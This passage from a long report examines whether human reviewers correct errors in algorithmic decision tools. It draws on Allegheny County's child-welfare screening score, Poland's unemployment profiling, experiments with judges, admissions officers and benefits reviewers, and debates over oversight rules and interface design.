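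When the screen marked a report as mandatory, screeners sent it for investigation 66 per cent of the time. The figure was 57 per cent for reports marked in error, whose corrected score was below 18. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and for 15 per cent of the others. The investigators had not seen the scores, so their decisions are some evidence that the screeners had judged well.

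The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had listened to the call and read the records, and their own assessment sometimes differed from the score. Using their own assessment worked better for finding children in danger than for sparing families an unnecessary visit. They still investigated most of the wrongly marked reports, and below the highest scores they treated families whose scores were too high much like the rest. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because the corrected score is also only a forecast.

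Among reports whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they had seen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these reports, it is unclear why introducing the tool raised the share they investigated from 58 to 71 per cent. Perhaps the new procedure made screeners read the records more carefully, or perhaps there were too few reports with badly understated scores to reveal a difference.

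De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Screeners could still open the original records, which were correct, and had time to do so. They had also learned the job without a score. The lack of an explanation may have helped too, since screeners who saw a list of reasons for the score might have skipped the records, though the list could also have exposed the zeros. The study could not test any of these suggestions. It also left open whether people hired after 2016, who have always had a score, would do as well.

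### Racial disparities with and without the staff

About 13 per cent of the county's residents are Black, but half of the neglect reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues asked whether the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been wider if the county had relied on the score alone. The county had never used the tool that way, so the researchers compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. They put the gap at 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 points under the staff's decisions.

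In April 2022, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a new set. *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the new set, and the table uses the corrected figures.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
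| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (imagined rule) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap under the staff's decisions was less than half of what the score alone would have produced, but almost the same as before the tool arrived. The staff therefore kept the score from widening the gap, but these figures give little sign that staff and score together narrowed it. The comparison is less even because the hypothetical score-only rule would also have led to many more investigations, covering 58 per cent of all children, compared with about 47 per cent of Black and white children under the staff. However, the original paper had found a narrower gap under the staff at every cut-off from 10 upwards.

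A narrower gap is an improvement only if the right children's cases are investigated. The first analysis found the score alone more accurate than the staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but with the corrected data the staff were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. Accuracy is hard to judge partly because an investigation can itself affect whether the county later removes a child, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision.

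The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. The staff complained that the score didn't properly account for the allegation itself. One caseworker had a report about a family with a long history of using public services and correctly predicted a high score. The score was 20, but the caseworker saw no use in an investigation because the child was already in custody. In another case, the tool recommended no investigation of a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker planned to investigate anyway because the allegation was serious and followed a similar one.

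Many staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had dealt with public agencies often, and too low if they had paid for private help. GroupLens (2022), a research group involved in the study, describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant. Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so discounting old records would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race. This could plausibly explain the earlier figures, but the interviews took place three years after the last decisions counted in those figures, when staff were using a later version of the tool.

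### The tool since 2018

The county replaced the first version in November 2018. The new one dropped public assistance records and added birth records. Another update followed in January 2019, after the available data changed, and a third version was in place by July 2019. Both studies of the staff's overrides therefore describe a tool the county no longer uses.

The newest evaluation, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, is based on 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, so an independent replication would be useful. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, although the gap partly widened again in later years. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by an estimated 1.7 points, but the statistical evidence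 for this is weaker.

That is a larger improvement than the 0.7 points in the table. The evaluation starts five years earlier and counts reports instead of children, which could account for some of the difference. In the evaluation, the gap narrowed most among high-scoring reports, where it fell by 6 points and stayed lower. For most of these reports, an investigation is the default and a supervisor must approve any exception.

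According to the 2022 research, staff discretion kept the gap between Black and white families down, while the 2026 evaluation attributes this effect to a rule that limits discretion. Both can be right, because they make different comparisons. Staff treated Black and white families more equally than the score alone would have, and a default to investigate led staff to treat high-scoring Black and white families more equally than before.

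The evaluation also looks for errors, counting a decision not to investigate as a mistake if the county placed a child from that report in foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell by 22 per cent for reports involving white children and by 11 per cent for those involving Black children. Foster care is an imperfect measure because it reflects what officials decided as well as what happened to the child. *Better Together?* (2025) offers some support from a field experiment elsewhere that randomized child-protection workers' access to a risk score. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-scoring children, but only about 4 per cent of the children involved were Black.

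### Three profiles for unemployed people in Poland

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A job centre clerk asked standard questions and entered the answers into a computer. The software scored each person's distance from the labour market and readiness to return to it, then assigned a profile. People in the first profile, rated close to finding work, mainly got job offers and advice. The second profile gave access to most training and subsidies. People in the third, rated furthest from work, could use only a few programmes, and some offices had almost nothing for them.

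The profile was officially decision support, and clerks could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw digital-rights group that studied the system, reported in 2015 that they had done so in 0.58 per cent of cases. This is the source of the common statement that clerks questioned fewer than 1 result in 100. The figure covers the system's early period, and the rate may have changed later. Accounts of the system say clerks changed so few profiles because they had too little time to consider each result, feared trouble with their superiors, and believed the computer was objective. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

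Clerks had good grounds to question the profiles. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, uses an imaginary employment office to show how a prediction can fail to serve the decision it is meant for. The office needs to know whom a programme would help, but its model predicts who will stay unemployed. The office's records also reflect who got help in the past, and they go out of date when the labour market changes. The paper is about machine-learning models, but a points-based questionnaire has the same weakness. Someone far from the labour market might gain more from a course than anyone else in the queue, yet being placed in the third profile could exclude them from it.

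Poland's profiling system ended because of a dispute about data. The country's human rights commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to set out what information job centres could collect for profiling. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' review was genuine. The state audit office had also criticised the system, and the government abolished it in 2019.

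### Why one group departed more often

Allegheny's screeners had better independent information than the Polish clerks. They heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and had to reach a recommendation before they saw the score. If a Polish clerk's interview covered only the standard questions, the clerk learned little beyond the data the software used, even though meeting the person face to face should have provided more information than a call. The clerk then had no independent judgement to compare with the profile.

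Workload probably also affected the two groups differently. Allegheny caseworkers had to write up the report whether or not they agreed with the score, so disagreeing took little extra work unless the screen showed that an investigation was mandatory. Polish clerks could finish the task by accepting the profile, but changing it took more thought while the next person waited.

Training is a less convincing explanation. Allegheny's screeners knew how to decide without a score, but many Polish clerks must also have advised unemployed people before 2014. If experience were enough to keep staff independent of an algorithm, more clerks should have been willing to disagree with it.

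How each office treated staff who overruled the tool seems more important. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how far child-welfare workers relied on a score. In Allegheny, at least two people read each report, and staff often discussed difficult ones across their cubicles, so nobody had to disagree with the tool alone. Polish clerks were personally answerable for any profile they changed but could blame the computer for one they left alone. Fear of blame can't fully explain the difference, though. Screeners overruled their tool much more often than the clerks did, even though a screener who ignores a high score before a child is badly hurt risks far worse consequences than a clerk who puts someone on the wrong course.

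All of this is inferred from two very different services, whose tools also differed in form. A screener in Allegheny County has to decide what to do about a score of 12, whereas a profile in a Polish job centre took effect unless the clerk changed it.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two offices each handle 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and staff in each office override 10, so both report an override rate of 10 per cent. In the first office, staff override the 10 wrong ones, so every final decision is right. In the second, they override 10 correct ones and accept the 10 wrong ones, so 20 final decisions are wrong.

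Thea Snow, then at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, gives the example of a social worker who gets a call about a child whom the tool rates as low risk. The social worker might escalate it because she has 20 years' experience with families like this one and the mother sounds severely ill on the phone. Or she might escalate a similar call because she heard that morning about another child's death. Both decisions would count as overrides, but only the first draws on evidence about the family.

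The override rate depends on what an agency counts. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff did not investigate 34 per cent of the reports marked as mandatory, while Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21 per cent. The two studies covered overlapping periods, but the first counted the marks that staff saw, including faulty ones, while the second used corrected scores and counted children. An override rate can also miss disagreement. A Polish clerk who thought a profile was wrong could have changed an answer and rerun the questionnaire, as an Australian assessor might, and the records would show no override.

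It is more useful to know whether staff override the machine more often when it is wrong. In Allegheny they rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken marks, compared with 34 per cent of all marks. That difference of 9 points is modest, but it is better evidence of the quality of their review than either percentage alone. Nobody has a comparable figure for Poland. The clerks' override rate of 0.58 per cent would have been about right if the questionnaire had misplaced only 1 person in 170, which is hard to believe of such a short questionnaire. An agency could test its own staff's overrides without waiting for a fault, by having experienced staff judge a random sample of cases without seeing the score and then checking whether overrides are concentrated where those judgements differ from the score.

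### When to use a limited number of overrides

Staff sometimes cannot act on every good reason to depart from a rule, because places are limited or managers limit exceptions. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model how a caseworker should decide which exceptions to make. Two households compete for one place in each period. The rule gives it to the needier household, but the other might benefit more. The caseworker can override the rule a fixed number of times and wants to do as much good as possible in total.

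The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least the expected value of keeping the override for later. For example, a caseworker might have one override and two days left. On half of all days, the needier household would also benefit more, so an override would gain nothing. On the other days, it would gain 8 points of welfare on average. Keeping the override for tomorrow is therefore worth half of 8, or 4 points, so she should use it today only if it would gain at least 4.

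How often she overrides depends on how the gains are distributed. In an office where every gain is 8, she overrides at the first opportunity, which comes on the first day half the time. In an office where nine gains in ten are worth 2 and one in ten is worth 62, the average is still 8 and the threshold still 4, but she passes up the gains of 2 and overrides on the first day only 1 time in 20. Her override rate is ten times as high in the first office, although she makes the best possible choice in both. Pokharel and colleagues also prove that multiplying every gain by the same amount leaves the rate unchanged, because the threshold rises by the same proportion, so a low rate does not show that little is at stake.

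The researchers compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers saw no score, so the researchers used a simple decision tree to reconstruct the usual rule and counted the decisions that broke it. When more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the rule, with the odds falling by 19 per cent for a typical rise in exits. This fits the idea that an override has less of a downside when places are free, but it also fits many other accounts of scarcity. The records do not show whether the overrides helped anyone, and the model assumes that a caseworker can see exactly how much each household would gain.

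Under the model, the Polish figure could also reflect clerks' fear of their superiors. They may have felt they could risk very few exceptions and saved them for the most obvious mistakes. If so, the remedy would be to make it safer for clerks to disagree, since more training would not change how many exceptions they dared to make.

Rationing overrides makes sense only where one person's gain is another's loss, as with housing places or visits by a limited number of investigators. It is a bad way to handle factual errors. If the population register still lists Lena's brother at her address, correcting the entry takes nothing another claimant is entitled to, so a caseworker should not have to save an override for it.

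## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct algorithmic errors

An override helps only when the software was wrong, and an office usually cannot tell whether it was. In an experiment, researchers can choose a task with a known answer, such as a pupil's real test result, and count both the errors that reviewers remove and the errors they introduce. Most experiments from 2019 to 2024 found that people did badly at correcting the software. Later studies have found large differences between individual reviewers, and some evidence that an algorithm's score does not easily sway experienced staff.

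### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 recommendations a month, and 800 of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which removes 240 errors. They also reverse 4 per cent of the 9,200 correct ones, which adds 368. The agency ends up with 800 − 240 + 368 = 928 wrong decisions, 128 more than without any review.

These reviewers have some skill, since they are 7.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones 11.5 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals produces many new errors.

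More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently when *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. In the example, *c*/*f* is 30/4, or 7.5, and (1 − *e*)/*e* is 0.92/0.08, or 11.5, so review increases the number of errors. To keep the number of errors the same, reviewers would have to correct 46 per cent of the wrong recommendations, or reverse only 2.6 per cent of the correct ones.

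The table shows what the same reviewers would do to software of different quality.

| Wrong recommendations | Ratio that *c*/*f* must exceed | Errors per 10,000 before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 | 3,700 |
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,720 |
| 8% | 11.5 | 800 | 928 |
| 2% | 49 | 200 | 532 |

The more accurate the software is, the more selective staff have to be about overriding it, so reviewers who greatly improve a poor tool can make a good one worse. This is awkward for an agency that defends its software as highly accurate and also promises that staff will catch its mistakes.

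The condition counts every error equally, which may be wrong for benefits. Suppose the reviewers mostly prevent wrongful refusals and mostly introduce wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, their 240 corrections prevent as much harm as 480 new errors would cause. The required ratio then falls to 5.75, and the review is worthwhile. An agency should therefore decide how harmful each kind of error is before it judges its reviewers by their accuracy.

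### Early experiments on prediction

In 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would miss their court date or be rearrested before trial. Only some workers saw an algorithm's risk score. The score improved people's estimates, but those who saw it still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own estimates. They also used the score in a racially biased way, tending to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. In a 2022 review of such research, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green concludes that people are typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm.

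Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether letting people change a recommendation improves the final result. In 2021, they gave 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, short profiles of American high-school pupils and asked them to predict each pupil's rank in a national maths test. Participants chose whether to get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers picked predictions that were almost identical and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the prediction unchanged and 184 could change it.

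Participants who could not change the prediction chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Being able to change it raised this by 7 percentage points and increased people's confidence in their answers from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their changes made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to change recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did change the ones with large errors, they made smaller changes. They also kept closer to the algorithm's recommendations than to those from humans, a sign of automation bias. The extra loss of accuracy from relying on the algorithm rather than on humans was too small to be statistically reliable.

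This result is worrying for an agency that wants its staff to catch the worst mistakes, but the participants had little chance of finding them. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used, they were judging a foreign school system, and nobody told them afterwards how well they had done. A caseworker who can ring Lena's employer can learn something that isn't in the software's data. The experiment is therefore a good test of reviewers who don't meet the second of the five conditions for a person who really decides, which is having evidence besides the machine's output.

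Giving reviewers independent evidence doesn't remove the problem either. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows bad advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. A benefits office is likely to overlook errors of omission, because its reviewers usually see only the claims the software has flagged.

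### Selective adherence and discrimination

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 that tested automation bias and selective adherence separately. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision using a prediction that other information contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments. This does not rule out overreliance on the algorithm, because people who trusted both sources too much would have produced the same result.

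The second experiment, with 904 people, did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result might not last as memory of the scandal fades.

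In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model, which used gender and nationality among other things, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

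The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. A third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair model, and a third had advice from the generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

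The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so their oversight did not stop the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Italians tended to prefer Italians and Germans to prefer Germans, and leaving nationality out of the model did not remove that preference. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

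In a conference summary of the study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases. Choosing between the two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so participants were not following it blindly. Their main failing was that they treated a tool they had been warned about the same as one they had been told was fair. This suggests that a printed warning may not be enough to make an agency's staff sceptical.

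Reviewers and their agency may also disagree about what counts as an error. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the officials who choose an algorithm to serve a policy from the staff who apply it to individuals. They show that staff can frustrate the policy even if they may change only a small share of the recommendations. For example, a ministry might want to help women return to work after raising children. Its software might assess 1,000 jobseekers and recommend 100 for a training course, including 40 of these women. A reviewer allowed to change 5 per cent of the decisions could change 50, enough to remove all 40 women. The reviewer may have good reasons, but the ministry would then be running a different policy from the one it chose. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that the ministry should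 choose an algorithm that would still do reasonably well if reviewers made the worst changes they were allowed to make.

### Judges and admissions officers

Judges in many American courts see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. They often depart from it, and Green cites evidence from several places that they do so mainly to detain people the tool recommended releasing. A reform in Kentucky made score-based recommendations the default. Judges were more likely to override them with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, so their discretion widened the racial gap, whereas the discretion of Allegheny's screeners had narrowed one.

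In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that those averages hide large differences between judges. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have broken the rules if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate how each judge's overrides compared with following the algorithm. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

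A judge who overrides at random reverses right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so the ratio *c*/*f* is 1. By the condition above, such a judge reduces errors only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. If one judge in ten can improve on the software, a court could learn from how those judges work, or give them the cases in which the software is least reliable. The court would first need enough data on each judge to tell skill from luck.

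Admissions officers at a selective American university appear to have been much less affected by an algorithm's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with the university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models on slightly different past data, and the models predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. However, they put 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

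This let the researchers measure the effect of a more favourable score without deliberately showing anyone a bad one. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. It also did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

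Lee and colleagues say that the results rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. So few applicants got in that a gain of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but the score could still have influenced their decisions enough to matter to some applicants.

It also cannot show that the officers corrected errors, since college admissions have no objectively correct decisions to compare theirs against. They may have ignored the score, or used it but paid little attention to small differences. The university presented the score as a rough signal for deciding which files to read first and never used it as a cut-off. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters. A benefits caseworker who sees "refuse" on the screen, with a file assembled by the same software, is in a much weaker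 position to catch an error.

Lee and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers decide which students to contact. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. As in Allegheny, staff's knowledge of a person from other sources seems to matter more than their formal right to disagree with the algorithm.

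Professional training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public of similar age and background in several countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to accept bad advice from the algorithm and less likely to reject good advice. But the cadets had passed a demanding selection process, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from training. Identifying a target on a screen is also very different from judging a family's income.

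### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that rules requiring a human reviewer can do harm even when the reviewer doesn't make individual decisions worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required agencies to test whether their staff could oversee an algorithm before they started using it.

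He thinks such rules make it easier to adopt flawed tools. For example, legislators who worry that a fraud score is inaccurate may still vote for it if they are promised that caseworkers will check every case. If the caseworkers cannot tell which scores are wrong, the tool is as inaccurate as before, but its opponents have lost their best argument. Without the promise, the agency might have had to improve the tool or abandon it.

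In Green's main example, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court was concerned about the tool's errors and biases but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

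An agency can also use human review to claim two incompatible advantages. Green reports that Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Both statements could be partly true, but it is hard to see why staff review should reassure anybody if the algorithm is more reliable than the staff. If it is less reliable, the service should not have praised its precision.

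Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would publish a report explaining why the decision is suitable for an algorithm and why this particular one is trustworthy. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the report would also need evidence that they can do so. Green suggests testing this oversight in a laboratory, first with ordinary people, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve new surveillance technology at an open meeting. The agency would still monitor its reviewers after approval, because the way people use a tool changes over time.

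In the earlier example, Green would have the agency measure *c* and *f* before claiming that review makes people safer. That is a modest demand for a system that could stop thousands of payments. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, researchers call for the EU to make such tests compulsory. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers acknowledge that oversight works in some settings, which is a reason to test each one.

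Green's proposal would leave decisions to people until the evidence justifies an algorithm, but it doesn't require similar evidence that unaided people decide well. An office might therefore have to keep a slow and biased process while it tests a better one. Laboratory results may also mislead in either direction. The Allegheny screeners resisted faulty scores better than most experiments would have predicted, while judges in Virginia relied less on their sentencing scores over time, according to Lee and colleagues. These are good reasons to treat a laboratory test as an initial requirement and to give more weight to what reviewers do once the system is running.

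Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms predates the newest field studies and now looks too sweeping when applied to experienced staff who have their own information. His point about the burden of proof has held up better, because results vary so much between courts and offices that an agency cannot assume its own staff resemble the successful ones.

### Reasons for a human that do not depend on accuracy

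Some people would want a human to decide even if review did nothing for accuracy. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns offers one reason when he argues that individual justice requires someone to assess a case on its own merits. A statistical model's assessment of Lena is based on what happened to past claimants who shared her recorded features. More data would place her in a smaller group, but the assessment would still be based on other people. A human can notice something that nobody thought to record and decide whether it should matter.

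In many cases officials have to decide what a good decision is, so Binns's argument is not only about accuracy, although a caseworker who notices something important may reach a better decision. An assessor can recognise that an 84-year-old carer who can no longer lift her husband has a claim to more help, even though no later event will prove the assessor right. Error rates cannot be calculated for such decisions because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Binns's argument therefore supports human judgement most strongly where the law leaves room for discretion, and gives little support to having a reviewer who only checks whether a form has arrived. It also depends on the reviewer paying careful attention to the case, which is not possible in two minutes.

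*Better Together?* also treats human oversight partly as a means to fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy. An official can explain a decision to the person it hurts, listen to a reply, and be disciplined or voted out of office for acting badly. Software can generate a list of reasons, but it can't be held accountable in these ways. A person who loses a home over a decision may reasonably want somebody to take responsibility for it, even if a different procedure would have produced the same result. This requires a named official who can change the outcome when someone objects, but the official doesn't have to approve every case beforehand.

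Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objects to turning such reasons into a general right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and a human appeal may bring back errors the machine had avoided. He thinks people would be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one whose predictions match actual outcomes and which meets proper standards of fairness. If Lena's claim depends only on whether her income is below a fixed limit, she would probably prefer a correct answer today to waiting six weeks for a sympathetic official.

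Huq's objection is strong against a right to a human in every case, but much weaker where the decision depends on a contested judgement. Green similarly would let trustworthy software make most decisions that need little discretion, and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people if the software is not trustworthy. For cases in between, he would combine the two only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. An office that followed this approach would reserve its reviewers' time for cases that require judgement.

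Holding reviewers answerable can also be unfair to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

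Green describes an apparent example in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the people who had used the match. The detectives should have checked it, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Disciplining the detectives would not make the system more accurate.

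A benefits office could easily treat Daniel, who handles 200 flagged claims a day, in the same way. He is formally responsible for every suspension, but his managers set the caseload and bought the software. It would be fairer to hold Daniel responsible for how he used the time and information he had, and his managers for whether he had enough of both. This would also serve Lena better, because an apology from Daniel would not fix the software that flagged her.

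### Which design measures help reviewers

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's advice has better experimental support than most other measures. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge criminal defendants with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly if they received it before forming their own judgement. Green's review also cites experiments in which making a preliminary judgement improved people's use of algorithms. In Allegheny, caseworkers already recommended whether to investigate before they ran the tool.

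The main drawback of requiring a first judgement is that it takes longer, because reviewers must work through the whole case instead of checking a suggestion. They may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice. A benefits office could limit the extra time by requiring a first judgement only for proposed refusals. It would also have to show reviewers the original records, since a first judgement based on the software's summary would not be independent.

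Studies in Green's review found that explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions and could make them trust wrong advice more. In one study, explanations made people trust the recommendations more even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The Joint Research Centre's interface showed participants how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, affected an applicant's grade, but they still followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Reviewers may take a list of reasons as a sign that someone has already thought the decision through.

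That is no reason to withhold explanations from the affected person, who can often check them. Lena knows her brother has moved out, but a reviewer cannot tell that from a list of reasons.

Telling reviewers how uncertain a prediction is might direct their attention to the right cases. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the official decides without it. Under selective friction, the official sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. Both measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

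H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one answer a probability of 100 per cent, and reaches its maximum of 1 when it gives both answers 50 per cent. If the office sets the threshold at 0.9, the software will intervene when it estimates a probability between about 32 and 68 per cent. A claim with a 60 per cent chance of containing an error has an entropy of 0.97 and would get a flag, while one with a 95 per cent chance has an entropy of 0.29 and would not.

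Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag to abstention on legal grounds. Predictions are often less certain for groups that are rare in the data, so abstention could send their members into a slower and less consistent process. The article analyses British law and does not test reviewers, and it leaves open whether flags improve decisions, because people often misread information about uncertainty. Flags are also weak in connected services, where an outdated address can lead to a wrong prediction made with high confidence, because entropy measures uncertainty in the prediction on the assumption that the records are correct. The reviewer might then look even less closely at Lena's claim because it had no flag.

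An agency could also plant cases with known errors among the real ones to see whether reviewers notice. Airport screening software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. None of the experiments above tested this in a public office, so the main argument for it is that it would let the agency directly estimate *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. Planting correct cases would let it estimate *f* directly too.

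The agency would need more test cases than it might expect. If reviewers caught 15 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent. The estimate of *f* must be even more precise, because in the opening example review is helpful when the rate is 2 per cent but harmful when it is 4 per cent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because reviewers may learn to spot an impossible date of birth but still miss a plausible address that is a year out of date. No test case should lead to a letter or a stopped payment for a real person.

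Protected review time, meaning a minimum period for each case that managers cannot cut, has a strong rationale but little direct evidence. Lee and colleagues mention laboratory research in which people under time pressure anchored on the score they saw. The admissions officers they studied were also short of time but did not appear to anchor on the score, perhaps because they had so much else to read. Extra time is unlikely to help a reviewer whose only evidence is the score, but could help one who can use it to call an employer. An agency could test this by giving half its reviewers twice as long for each case and comparing how the two groups handle the same planted errors.

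## Automated eligibility checks in South Africa and Spain, and the right to contest them

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. Software alone checks whether they qualify, so the applicant is often the only person who can notice a mistake. A constitutional case that reached the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026 concerns, among other issues, what applicants can do about such mistakes. In Spain, the main question in a similar dispute was whether outsiders could read the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who is entitled to cheaper electricity.

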